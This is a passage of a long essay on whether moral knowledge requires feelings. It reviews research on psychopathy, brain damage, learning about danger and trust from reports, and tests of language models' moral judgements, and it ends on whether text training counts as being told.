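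Harms that consist largely of a feeling may be an exception. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that people with high and low psychopathy scores judged physical harm in much the same way. But the high scorers saw no moral difference between threatening someone with injury and doing something that neither frightened nor hurt anyone. The researchers think that high scorers don't understand that fear is bad in itself. If so, lacking a feeling can keep people from recognizing that some acts are wrong, as well as from caring about them. But the high scorers may have understood that the victim was terrified and thought it unimportant. Asking people whether an act is acceptable can't rule this out.

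According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, young offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with those traits. The adults may have matured, learning late what other people learn early, perhaps with less help from feeling. Or they may only have got better at giving the answers people want to hear, which still requires knowing what other people would approve of.

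### Early and late damage to the prefrontal cortex

Nearly all the adults in these studies grew up with at least some moral feeling, which might have helped them learn right from wrong. Studies of brain damage can partly separate the role of feeling in learning morality from its role in applying it later. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, is important for emotion and decision-making. People who damage it as adults usually keep their memory, language and general intelligence. But *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* describes them as typically self-centred, lacking in empathy and emotionally flat, apart from outbursts, often from frustration.

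These patients still know the moral rules and social conventions they learned before the injury, but they judge some cases differently. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reviews studies in which they were more willing than other people to approve of harming one person to benefit several. Healthy people whose skin shows a stronger stress response to such dilemmas approve of the harm less often. The patients approved without first showing this response.

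People who suffer the damage in early childhood seem to lose more. In 1999 Steven Anderson and his colleagues described two people, aged 20 and 23, who had been injured as infants. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* reports that both lacked empathy and behaved amorally. Like patients injured as adults, they had normal basic intelligence, but they also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems, as if they had never properly learned the rules.

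Bradley Taber-Thomas and his colleagues followed this up in 2014 with a larger group. They gave people simple moral scenarios, some of which offered a selfish benefit for breaking a rule or hurting someone. Patients with early damage approved of the selfish act more often than other people did, while patients injured as adults rejected selfish rule-breaking as often as anyone else. People with psychopathy answered more like the patients with early damage. This seems to conflict with the small effects in the meta-analysis, but the standard dilemmas may miss a tendency to excuse harm done for one's own benefit, because people in them usually do harm to save others.

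One possible conclusion is that people need feelings to acquire moral knowledge but can keep most of it without them. The depressed doctor, who has stopped caring but can still say why neglect is wrong, would then be like the patients injured as adults. The Martian would be unable to acquire moral knowledge, because it never had any feelings to learn with.

University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* says that patients with early injuries can reveal whether a brain area is necessary for acquiring a moral ability. The evidence supports a weaker claim about feelings, because the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also helps people make decisions and control impulses. A child with damage there may have trouble learning from a scolding for reasons that have little to do with sympathy. The child may also lose friends, and with them many chances to learn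 what friends owe each other. And a patient who approves of a selfish act may know that other people call it wrong and not mind.

The patients also learned from parents and teachers, who correct a child a few times and expect her to understand. If early damage removes some of the shared responses that McDowell thinks such teaching relies on, it isn't surprising that a few corrections aren't enough. But this doesn't show what the same child could have learned from ten thousand stories that each came with a moral verdict.

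Researchers can't remove a feeling from randomly chosen children and see what they fail to learn, so all of this research compares people who already differ in other ways. The conditions that remove a feeling most completely are also very rare, which is why the pain studies had only twelve or thirteen patients and Anderson's report had two. And everyone in these studies has had some bad feelings. Pain-insensitive patients can grieve, people with psychopathy can feel pain, and patients with prefrontal damage get frustrated. Unlike the Martian, they all know from experience what it is to want something to stop.

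## Learning about danger and trust by being told

Psychologists can take people with ordinary feelings, put some of them through an event and only tell the others about it. This gives a cleaner comparison than studying patients does. The people who are only told resemble Martin more than Agnes, because they have felt fear, pain and disappointment before.

### Fear of a danger known only from words

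Elizabeth Phelps and her colleagues told volunteers that they might get an electric shock when they saw one colour, and that another colour was safe. The volunteers had never had a shock with either colour. According to *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), the left amygdala, one of a pair of small brain structures important for fear, still responded more to the threatening colour. The stronger this response, the more their skin showed signs of sweating. So being told about a danger can produce some of the bodily signs of fear as well as a belief.

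The volunteers presumably disliked shocks already, so the instructions only had to link an existing fear to a colour. Joan's letter could make Martin nervous around her colleague in the same way. The result is also consistent with Fletcher's claim that bare verdicts rarely produce the matching feelings, because the instructions gave a reason for fear rather than just calling the colour bad.

A person can also know about a danger without fearing it. A patient known as S.P., who had a damaged amygdala, was shown a blue square paired with mild shocks. Her skin reacted normally to the shocks but never to the square, although she said she had known from very early on that the square meant a shock was coming.

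In 2004 Andreas Olsson and Phelps compared three ways of learning that a face was dangerous. One group got shocks when they saw the face, another watched someone else get them, and a third was only told by the experimenters that the face would come with shocks. When people could see the faces clearly, all three groups reacted more to the dangerous face than to a safe one. The third group's reaction replicated the earlier finding about instructions. When the faces appeared too briefly for people to notice them, the first two groups still reacted more to the dangerous one, but the third group didn't.

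If this is right, Joan may tense up at a colleague's tone of voice before she has noticed it, whereas Martin has to notice the tone and remember what her letter says about it. But the group that only watched also reacted, so people don't need to suffer a harm themselves to react this quickly. Martin might have learned to do so by seeing Joan's face in the lift. However, some participants may have noticed the brief faces, and a laboratory shock is a much simpler danger than a gossiping colleague.

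For dangers that people notice, being told may be enough to change what they do. Simon Dymond and colleagues found in 2012 that people told how to avoid a shock did so about as often as people who had learned by trial and error.

### Trust in a partner known from a biography

Researchers often study trust with a game in which one player can keep some money or hand it to a partner. Money handed over grows, and the partner decides whether to give some back. In *Getting to Know You* (King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues, 2005), pairs played this game over many rounds. How generously one player repaid strongly predicted how much the other trusted her next, as one would expect if people learn whom to trust from experience.

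In *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward*, Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005) had participants read vivid stories from the lives of three partners, which made one seem morally good, one neutral and one bad. Participants then decided repeatedly whether to risk money on each partner. All three paid back equally often, but participants went on taking more risks with the "good" one.

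The caudate nucleus, a brain region that helps people learn from rewards, normally responds differently to good and bad results. In this experiment it did so clearly with the neutral partner, weakly with the "bad" partner and not at all with the "good" one. Delgado and colleagues suggest that people rely less on trial and error once they have an opinion of someone's character. This fits Jones's view that trust can survive contrary evidence.

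Elsa Fouragnan and colleagues found something similar in 2013, when twenty people played repeated trust games with or without information about their partners' reputations. Players who had the information kept relying on it even when their own experience cast doubt on it. Both studies were small, but both found that what people have read about someone can affect their trust in that person for a long time and even make them slower to learn from what that person does.

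Joan's letter would therefore probably make Martin wary of her colleague, perhaps for longer than the colleague deserved. It is less clear that the letter would make him slower to confide in the next friendly person at work. Delgado's participants read about the same partners they then dealt with, whereas Martin would have to apply a story about one person to someone else. The partners were also hypothetical, and losing a small stake to one of them is very different from having a friend repeat a secret.

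### What a few dealings can miss

The biographies in Delgado's experiment were misleading, but people can learn from an accurate report what they haven't experienced themselves. Suppose Martin has a colleague who betrays one confidence in ten, independently each time. The chance that she keeps seven in a row is 0.9^7, or about 0.48, so after seven dealings with her, Martin has nearly an even chance of never having seen a betrayal.

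The seven secrets she has kept should reassure him only a little. Suppose he began by thinking it equally likely that she never betrays anyone and that she betrays one confidence in ten. He should still think there is about a one in three chance that she betrays one in ten. If she does, he would need to tell her 29 secrets to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one betrayal, and few people tell a colleague that many.

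If he does see a betrayal in those seven dealings, he will probably overestimate how often she betrays people. Even one betrayal in seven is 14 percent, so any rate he works out from his own experience will be either too low or too high. A reliable note that she has repeated about a tenth of what people told her would serve him better.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, showed how much this matters for people's choices. They gave a hundred students in Haifa problems that each offered two options, usually a gamble and a sure thing. Half the students read the possible results and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it would pay, before making one choice for real money, at two cents a point.

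| Gamble | Sure alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 points | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The last gamble is most like trusting someone who occasionally betrays you. Twice as many students took it after trying the buttons as after reading the odds. Students who tried the buttons generally chose as if rare results mattered less than their probability warranted, while those who read the odds chose as if rare results mattered more. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

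Much of it comes from stopping too soon. In the problem with the 10 percent chance of winning 32, the typical student pressed the button offering that chance seven times, and 18 of the 25 students (72 percent) never saw the win. If everyone had pressed it exactly seven times, one would expect 48 percent to miss it. Some students pressed it fewer times, which made them more likely to miss the win, though luck probably played a part too.

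*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, found the gap in combined data from more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. On the simplest measure, choices in the two conditions differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points in the expected direction. People who learned from experience failed to see at least one possible result in 36 percent of cases. But small samples don't fully explain the gap, because a gap remained even when the frequencies people saw closely matched the true probabilities.

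The size of the gap depends on the type of choice. Wulff and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one. When both options were risky, the gap almost disappeared on the simplest measure and shrank considerably on another. If this carries over to trust, the gap matters most when Martin is deciding whether to tell anyone his secret, since keeping quiet is the safe option. It should matter less when he has already decided to talk and is choosing between two colleagues.

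That condition may well not hold. Olschewski (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, notes that researchers mostly use a simplified task in which people choose between two options based on numbers. The options have no motives, and a bad outcome doesn't feel like a betrayal. A single real betrayal might affect the victim so strongly that they give it far too much weight, as Joan may have done when she stopped telling people at work anything.

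Written accounts of betrayal also rarely include probabilities. If twenty of the colleague's acquaintances each reported on seven secrets, Martin would have reports of 140 occasions, and the chance that none of them involved a betrayal would be less than one in two million. But people are much more likely to write a letter about a broken confidence than about a kept one. A reader who treats such letters as a fair sample will overestimate how common betrayal is, and the experiments suggest that he may give too much weight even to an accurate figure.

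### Other people's reports of how something felt

Martin may also want to know how bad a betrayal would feel. He could imagine one or ask Joan how bad hers was. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) describes two experiments by Gilbert and his colleagues that suggest he should ask her.

In the first, women students each predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date, then went on it. Time reports that some women saw the man's photograph and a profile listing things like his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only how another woman had rated a date with him, from 1 to 100. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, seeing the other woman's rating halved the average error in the women's predictions. Yet 75 percent of the women thought the photograph and profile would have given the more accurate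 prediction.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that someone would supposedly use to sort them into one of three personality types. Half of them read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being given each one. The others made their predictions knowing only how another student had felt about getting the worst type. All 88 then got the worst type, which included people who "sacrifice their beliefs because they seek contentment rather than challenge". Knowing how the other student had felt reduced the error in students' predictions of their own feelings by 63 percent.

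The speed-dating result is less secure, because it is based on only 25 women's predictions. Also, after making her prediction, each woman received the information she hadn't yet seen, so she knew the other woman's rating before she met the man. If that rating influenced how much she enjoyed the date, it would have looked like a better predictor than it was.

Gilbert accepts that reports also have limits. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) explains that they are less useful when people's reactions vary widely, and that they need to be recent because people misremember how they felt. Most people dislike having a secret repeated, so Martin should learn a good deal from Joan's report, but it would probably have been more accurate in the week the secret was repeated than ten years later.

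Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, tested the same idea on illness. They asked 639 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine having a chronic condition and predict how happy they would be after a year. One group read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. A second group wasn't told what the condition was, but learned that ten people with it rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average. A third group got both the description and the rating.

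People who had only the rating made predictions closest to 6.5, though still below it. People who had only the description made the lowest predictions, and those with both came in between. So the patients' report helped, but people trusted it less when they could also picture the dialysis. Walsh and Ayton couldn't check the predictions against the students' own experience of kidney disease, so they had to assume that the students would feel much as the patients did. Patients who have adapted to an illness may also use a happiness scale differently from healthy students, so the students' predictions may have been less mistaken than they look.

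Later experiments by some of Gilbert's collaborators found that a stranger's report is only sometimes a better guide than a description of the event. It seems safest to conclude that such reports are often better evidence than people think. But they are evidence about how good or bad an experience will be, and a woman who correctly predicts that she will rate her date at 80 may still have no idea what talking to the man will be like. Her knowledge meets Cath's bronze standard, which is enough for many decisions.

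### Judging pain while in pain

*What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), by Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell and George Loewenstein, seems at first to support the opposite view. According to Carnegie Mellon University, nearly all laws against torture define it by how severe the pain is, so anyone applying them has to judge how much a treatment hurts. The paper reports four experiments in which people made such judgements about interrogation methods. In all four, people who were feeling even a mild version of the pain a method causes were more likely to call that method torture, or unethical, than people who weren't.

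The Association for Psychological Science's *Does the “Empathy Gap” Encourage Torture?* describes an experiment in which some participants held an arm in ice water while answering questions about exposing prisoners to cold. Others held an arm in room-temperature water. A third group put an arm in ice water and answered ten minutes later. According to Pacific Standard's *What Is Torture?*, the ice water no longer affected their answers by then.

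The fourth experiment indicated that the difference arises because people who aren't in pain underestimate pain, not because people in pain exaggerate it. If so, many people who draft interrogation rules set the threshold for torture too high, because they are usually comfortable when they write them. All four experiments come from one team, so an independent replication would be useful.

The study is a problem for the view that a burn patient keeps moral knowledge about pain that Agnes lacks. Feeling the pain at that moment helped people in the ice water experiment judge it, but past experience didn't correct their judgement, though all of them had presumably been cold before and one group had been painfully cold ten minutes earlier. This is what we would expect if, as Tye holds, acquaintance lasts only as long as the experience does. The study also suggests that the patient may underestimate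 how painful his burns were by the time he writes his memoir, unless he kept a diary in hospital.

Nordgren's result is compatible with Gilbert's because the participants who weren't in pain knew what the interrogators did but had no ratings from prisoners who had been through it. They had to imagine how the cold would feel, and Gilbert found that people do this badly. His experiments suggest asking people who have undergone the treatment, preferably soon afterwards, how bad it was. Neither study compared this remedy with ice water, so a useful experiment would test whether a comfortable official who reads prisoners' ratings judges a cold cell more accurately than one with an arm in ice water.

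Reports might be the better guide in some respects. A prisoner can describe a third night in a cold cell, while an official who puts his arm in ice water feels only a few minutes of pain. That pain may also change only how he judges cold, leaving him as complacent as before about isolation or lack of sleep. But a report helps only if he believes it. The students in Walsh and Ayton's study gave patients' ratings less weight when they also had a description to imagine from. An official deciding whether to permit a method will nearly always have a description of it, so he might do better to read how prisoners rated the cold before he reads the description of the cell.

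## What text-trained models recover about feelings, harm and trust

Nobody can test how much the Martian would learn from its books, but researchers can test text-trained models. The simplest tests use single words.

### Rating words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with the ratings of four models. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys. People rated general qualities of each word, such as how pleasant or exciting its meaning is, and how much they experience the thing it names through six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. Interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body, was the closest the surveys came to measuring pain. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and an early Gemini, all long since replaced.

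Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with each other. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 came close to people on interoception, while the other three models fell far short.

GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, rated how good or bad words' meanings are, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. However, the instructions asked how arousing "human beings think each word is", and a reader can answer that from what people write. A high correlation shows that the model has learned how people feel about things like funerals and birthdays, which is at most what Cath calls bronze-standard knowledge.

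GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, tended to show larger gains over their text-only predecessors on qualities that people associate with sight, such as how easy a thing is to picture. A quality's link to sight accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26 percent in Gemini's. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so training on images may not fully explain this pattern.

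Results from 2026 make images look less important. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality, taste and movement. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 on average, compared with about 0.87 between two groups of people. Large models now rate sensory qualities well, and so do some small text-only models. One of these, Qwen3 8B, reached a correlation of 0.81 on the senses, while a model of the same size and family that also handles images reached only 0.30.

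Models are still weak on movement, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom write about how they move, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, models lack this knowledge because nobody thought it worth writing down, and Agnes might miss ordinary facts about pain for the same reason.

Training on people's ratings can fill much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on such ratings. Before this, the correlations between its ratings and people's ranged from −0.08 to 0.51 across the eleven senses and body parts. Afterwards, seven of the eleven were above 0.8. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone also improved its English ratings of movement, so it had learned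 more than a list of answers. But training in a question-and-answer format hardly improved its ratings. What the model learned about the senses seems to have depended partly on the kind of question it practised on.

### What comes to mind

A rating task specifies which quality the model should consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also repeated two experiments in which people list whatever comes to mind for an abstract word. For "art", someone might list a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. They sorted the answers into categories, such as emotion and inner states, and checked whether each model used a category for the same words as people did.

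No model's average correlation with people was above 0.38 in the first experiment or 0.37 in the second. Two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97 in the first and 0.92 in the second. The table compares four models' ratings with their lists in the first experiment.

| Model | Rating the senses | Rating movement | Rating emotion, morality and thought | Listing freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
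| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The leading models listed more word associations than people did, but fewer emotions and inner states. Models resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better, and the best result came from Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. Models that had only been pretrained, without the later training that turns them into assistants, were moderately closer to people, so the later training probably accounts for part of the gap.

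The first experiment compared the models' English answers with those of people who had responded to German words, which might have lowered the correlations a little. But the second experiment used different words and categories and gave nearly the same result.

A model can report that a word has a lot to do with emotion, yet mention emotion less when nobody asks about it. Similarly, some blind people knew the colours of fruits but didn't use them to group the fruits. But a list of associations isn't a moral judgement, so it matters more whether a model that reads about a rushed dressing change would mention the pain without prompting.

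### Noticing what matters in a case

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Discerning What Matters*. Six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 moral cases from published research. They said which features of each case mattered morally, how much each mattered and why, what conclusion followed, and what further information would help. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the lay people on any question, and four did better at picking out the features that mattered.

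In the first experiment, the case writers had already left out nearly everything irrelevant. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words, and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant facts, and none did better. Both the models and professional philosophers gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as lay people.

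The shortfall was modest. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did worst, had an estimated score that implies judges would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 41 percent of the time. The comparison also slightly favored the humans, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each case but only the first answer from each model.

Members of the same group have since reported better results for newer models. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then repeated the task with distractions, such as a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. A separate program scored how similar in meaning the new lists were to the old ones, with 1 meaning identical. The models averaged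 between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69. A tiny model from 2024 fell to about the level of unrelated cases under some distractions, so the measure can detect failure.

But a stable list isn't necessarily a good one. A model that answered every case with "someone may get hurt and someone may be treated unfairly" would be perfectly stable. The average similarity can also stay high when one vital feature is lost. Suppose nine of a list's ten features have counterparts in the new list with a similarity of 0.85, but the closest match for the tenth, which decides the case, is 0.60. The average is still 0.825. No people took this test, so it doesn't show whether the newer models would now do better than lay people on the noisy cases.

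Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that models leave out points they could have made. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. Three leading models covered 68 to 72 percent of the philosophers' points when they discussed the dilemmas, and 84 to 89 percent when they had to write such checklists themselves. As with rating words versus listing associations, models do better when the task spells out what to look for.

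However, four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 percent with their checklists, and one of them, Mistral 7B, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in open discussion, the small models covered only 54 to 58 percent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. It seems at least as likely that a long, fairly generic checklist will cover most of what a philosopher writes about almost any dilemma.

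The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on all three studies, goes further in his essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He says models are better than people, including philosophers, at identifying what matters in written cases. The published comparisons with people don't support this. Philosophers took part only in the noisy experiment, where no model did better than the lay people.

The essay also describes an experiment that comes close to changing one fact at a time. Lazar's group wrote series of seven statements, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the one before. Models could put the seven in order about 97 percent of the time. The models then chose repeatedly between each statement and an unrelated alternative. A consistent judge would choose the stronger statements more often, but the best models scored only 70 to 80 percent on this measure of consistency. So a model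 can recognise that one reason is stronger than another without giving it more weight when choosing.

### Familiar cases and misleading averages

One problem with nearly all these results is that the test may have been in a model's training data. Kilov and colleagues raise this concern about their own first experiment, which used cases from published datasets. A model might have been repeating text about those cases instead of judging them, though the researchers didn't measure how much the cases overlapped with the training text. Their second experiment used new cases, but these were also noisier, so the models' worse results could be due to either change. Testing tidy new cases and noisy old ones as well would separate the effects of novelty and noise.

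The models may also have seen the word ratings in training, because both surveys used by Xu and colleagues are public. But that would more easily explain why models match people's answers than why they differ. In the second listing experiment, people's original answers were also public, yet the models listed different kinds of things than people did.

GPT-5.4 wrote the cases for the 1,000-case study, using themes that Claude Opus 4.6 had suggested, and both models then took the test. They can't have memorised these new cases, but they may find it easier to analyse the sort of case that a model would write. The human answers can also be unreliable, because people who take online surveys sometimes paste in text from a chatbot. In one study the researchers cite, AI tools had helped to produce up to 45 percent of the submissions. A model's agreement with such answers is very weak evidence that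 it agrees with people.

The second problem is that a high score can hide serious errors. A correlation measures how similarly a model and people order the cases, so a model that rated every act two points more harshly than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. A model may also match people's answers only when the wording is familiar. If it judges 950 ordinary cases correctly and gets 50 reworded ones wrong, it scores 95 percent, yet it may have learned little more than which phrases usually go with which verdicts.

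Kilov and colleagues describe a 2022 paper in which Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman worked with models that scored higher than people on a set of ethics questions. Albrecht's team could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything that mattered morally.

Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues (2026) shifted newer models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent by adding irrelevant emotional text, even in cases with little ambiguity. Yet the 1,000-case study included Shaw's emotional stories among its distractions and found that the models' lists of features stayed much the same. The stories may change how a model weighs features without changing which ones it identifies. Testing this would require collecting lists and verdicts from the same models on the same cases.

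McDowell's supporters could cite such results as mistakes no sensible person would make. But moods may sway people's moral emotions too, as Hutton accepts, and people might judge more harshly after reading a sad story. The results support McDowell only if people's verdicts shift much less than the models' do.

### Condemning acts that harm nobody

Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when someone keeps condemning an act after failing to find any reason against it. They often study it with stories about harmless taboo violations, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. People's verdicts in these cases seem to come from feeling rather than from noticing any harm, so one might expect a judge who had only read about disgust to see nothing wrong with the acts.

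*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports tests of GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on stories of this kind. The models rated the acts almost as wrong as people do. As with people, their ratings of wrongness depended on how bothersome they rated an act, not on how harmful they rated it.

The models could have connected disgust with wrongness without anything bothering them. People who write that an act is disgusting often write that it is wrong too, so a model that learns to predict such writing will link the two. Psychologists have also published and discussed these stories for decades, so the training data very likely included some of them. A better test would use taboos that nobody has written about. Researchers could, for example, invent a society with unfamiliar rules about the dead and describe its customs without calling any act disgusting or wrong.

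In a second experiment, GPT-5 had to carry out requests as well as judge them. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped with them when asked. It always refused in a comparison case where the user openly meant harm. The paper treats this gap between judging and acting as a serious limitation, and the gap resembles what Marshall and colleagues suspect about psychopathic people, who may know what is wrong without caring much about it. But a tolerant person might also find a neighbour's dinner revolting and still help cook it. Helping with a harmless act that one disapproves of isn't obviously a fault, and the model's refusal to help with a harmful one suggests that it can tell the two apart.

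### Moral categories inside models

Some researchers examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence, because correct answers don't show how the model arrived at them. At each stage these numbers form a long list, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the positions for sentences about cruelty consistently lie to one side of those for other sentences, researchers can find the direction that leads from one group to the other. They can then shift a sentence's position along that direction and see whether the model's answer changes.

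In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined how 14 openly available models represent the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models had a distinct direction for each concern, and these directions matched the way people had labelled Reddit posts. Pushing along a direction changed the models' moral answers in predictable ways. The directions were already present after pretraining, although later training altered them. So models seem to pick up these moral distinctions by learning to predict text, without being taught the categories.

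Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found that such directions also partly overlap. In small models, the directions for six moral concerns (the same five and liberty) had an average similarity of about 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for comparable non-moral topics. But Reblitz-Richardson notes that the overlap might reflect emotional charge rather than morality. A sentence about cruelty is usually more upsetting than one about gardening, and nobody has yet tested the moral sentences against equally upsetting ones about floods or illness.

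*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) addressed a similar doubt. If part of a model affects whether it completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong", that part might respond to the moral content, to any judgement of how someone behaves, or just to the word "morally".

To tell these apart, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only a few words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. In some pairs one phrase was morally worse, in others it was more reckless, ruder, uglier or worse reasoned, and in a third group it described a worse thing or situation. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers then gave the phrases to 14 small and medium-sized open models, with and without the word "morally"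 at the end.

They concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one phrase of a pair to the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. The ten heads in each model that had earlier seemed to be moral turned out to be general-purpose. With the word "morally" present, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about prudence, manners, taste or reasoning. Without it, their share was about 10 percent smaller on the moral pairs.

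The heads affect moral verdicts. On a separate set of 400 ethical scenarios, removing them eliminated 37 to 39 percent of the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 percent for removing ten random heads. But the models use much the same components to evaluate a theft, a rude remark, a risky shortcut, and even phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody is to blame.

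Liga and colleagues also tested finer patterns in the models' numbers, which earlier analysis had marked as moral. These patterns responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to the phrase's content. A researcher who had used only moral sentences ending in that word could easily have mistaken the patterns for detectors of moral content. The finding shows that such results depend heavily on which sentences are compared. It doesn't overturn Yu and colleagues' results, because Yu and colleagues compared moral wrongs with breaches of convention.

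The models could still tell moral matters from others. When Liga and colleagues asked what a pair was a matter of, the models gave the top rank to the category people had chosen between 81 and 92 percent of the time. But removing or replacing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models where the researchers tried it. So these models can recognise when a question is moral, but they make little use of this in answering it. That needn't count against them, since psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement.

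### Betrayal and trust

Loyalty and betrayal appear among Reblitz-Richardson's six concerns, Yu and colleagues' five, and the categories behind the 1,000 cases. In Moral Foundations Theory, loyalty mostly means what people owe to their group, such as a team or a country. But Joan's colleague repeated something that one person had told her in confidence, which isn't disloyalty to a group. A model might have a clear direction for treason and still judge office gossip poorly. None of the three studies tests models on whether a particular remark breaks a confidence or on whom to trust.

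Joan's letter would suit a direct test, because a researcher could change one fact at a time. In one version the colleague might have told a friend, in another a doctor, or a manager who had asked why Joan was away. Joan might already have told half the office, or the colleague might have been trying to find out how to support her. If a model's verdicts changed when people's did, including on versions unlike anything in print, it would have learned more about betrayal than a definition and a few typical stories.

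Testing what a model has learned about trust would take a different experiment. The researcher could tell the model that a colleague has repeated, say, three of the 30 secrets she was told, and ask whether to tell her another. The risk on that record is about one in ten, but a model that has read millions of stories about broken confidences might overestimate it, as Martin would if he relied on letters like Joan's.

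## Whether what a model holds is moral knowledge

Suppose a text-trained model is given Joan's letter and correctly answers that her colleague did wrong. Eleanor had a true moral belief about eating meat, and most philosophers in this debate would say she knew it if she got it from a reliable friend. It is harder to say that the model knows its answer, because it may not have taken anyone's word for anything and may not believe its own answer.

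### Whether training on text is a way of being told

Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks this probably rules out current AI systems as testifiers, since they probably have no intentions. The requirement is less of a problem when a model would be the recipient. The burn patients meant to tell their readers about the dressings, and didn't need to know who those readers would be. So the training text contains plenty of testimony, but it doesn't follow that a model receives that testimony by being trained on it.

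In Faulkner's terms, a hearer can trust a speaker or use his words as evidence, as a doctor uses a rash to diagnose an illness. Pretraining looks more like using evidence. The training program adjusts the network to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was true. If a man writes in his memoir that his wife deserved to be hit, training makes the network slightly more likely to produce that sentence in a similar setting. It does the same with a patient's sentence about a cruel nurse.

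But a doctor also reasons from the rash to measles, while nothing in pretraining requires a model to reason from "people write that rushed dressing changes are cruel" to "rushed dressing changes are cruel". If a model takes that step, it probably does so when developers train it to answer questions instead of continuing a document. Some of this later training is closer to ordinary telling, for example when developers use a written statement of the values they want the model to follow. A user who pastes in Joan's letter also tells the model something in a fairly ordinary sense.

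Pretraining therefore seems to supply evidence about what people write, and later training seems to turn some of that evidence into answers. If so, the case for optimism about moral testimony doesn't directly apply to models. That case shows that a hearer can know something because a knowledgeable speaker told her. A model's knowledge, if it has any, would need a different defence.

### Belief and knowledge in language models

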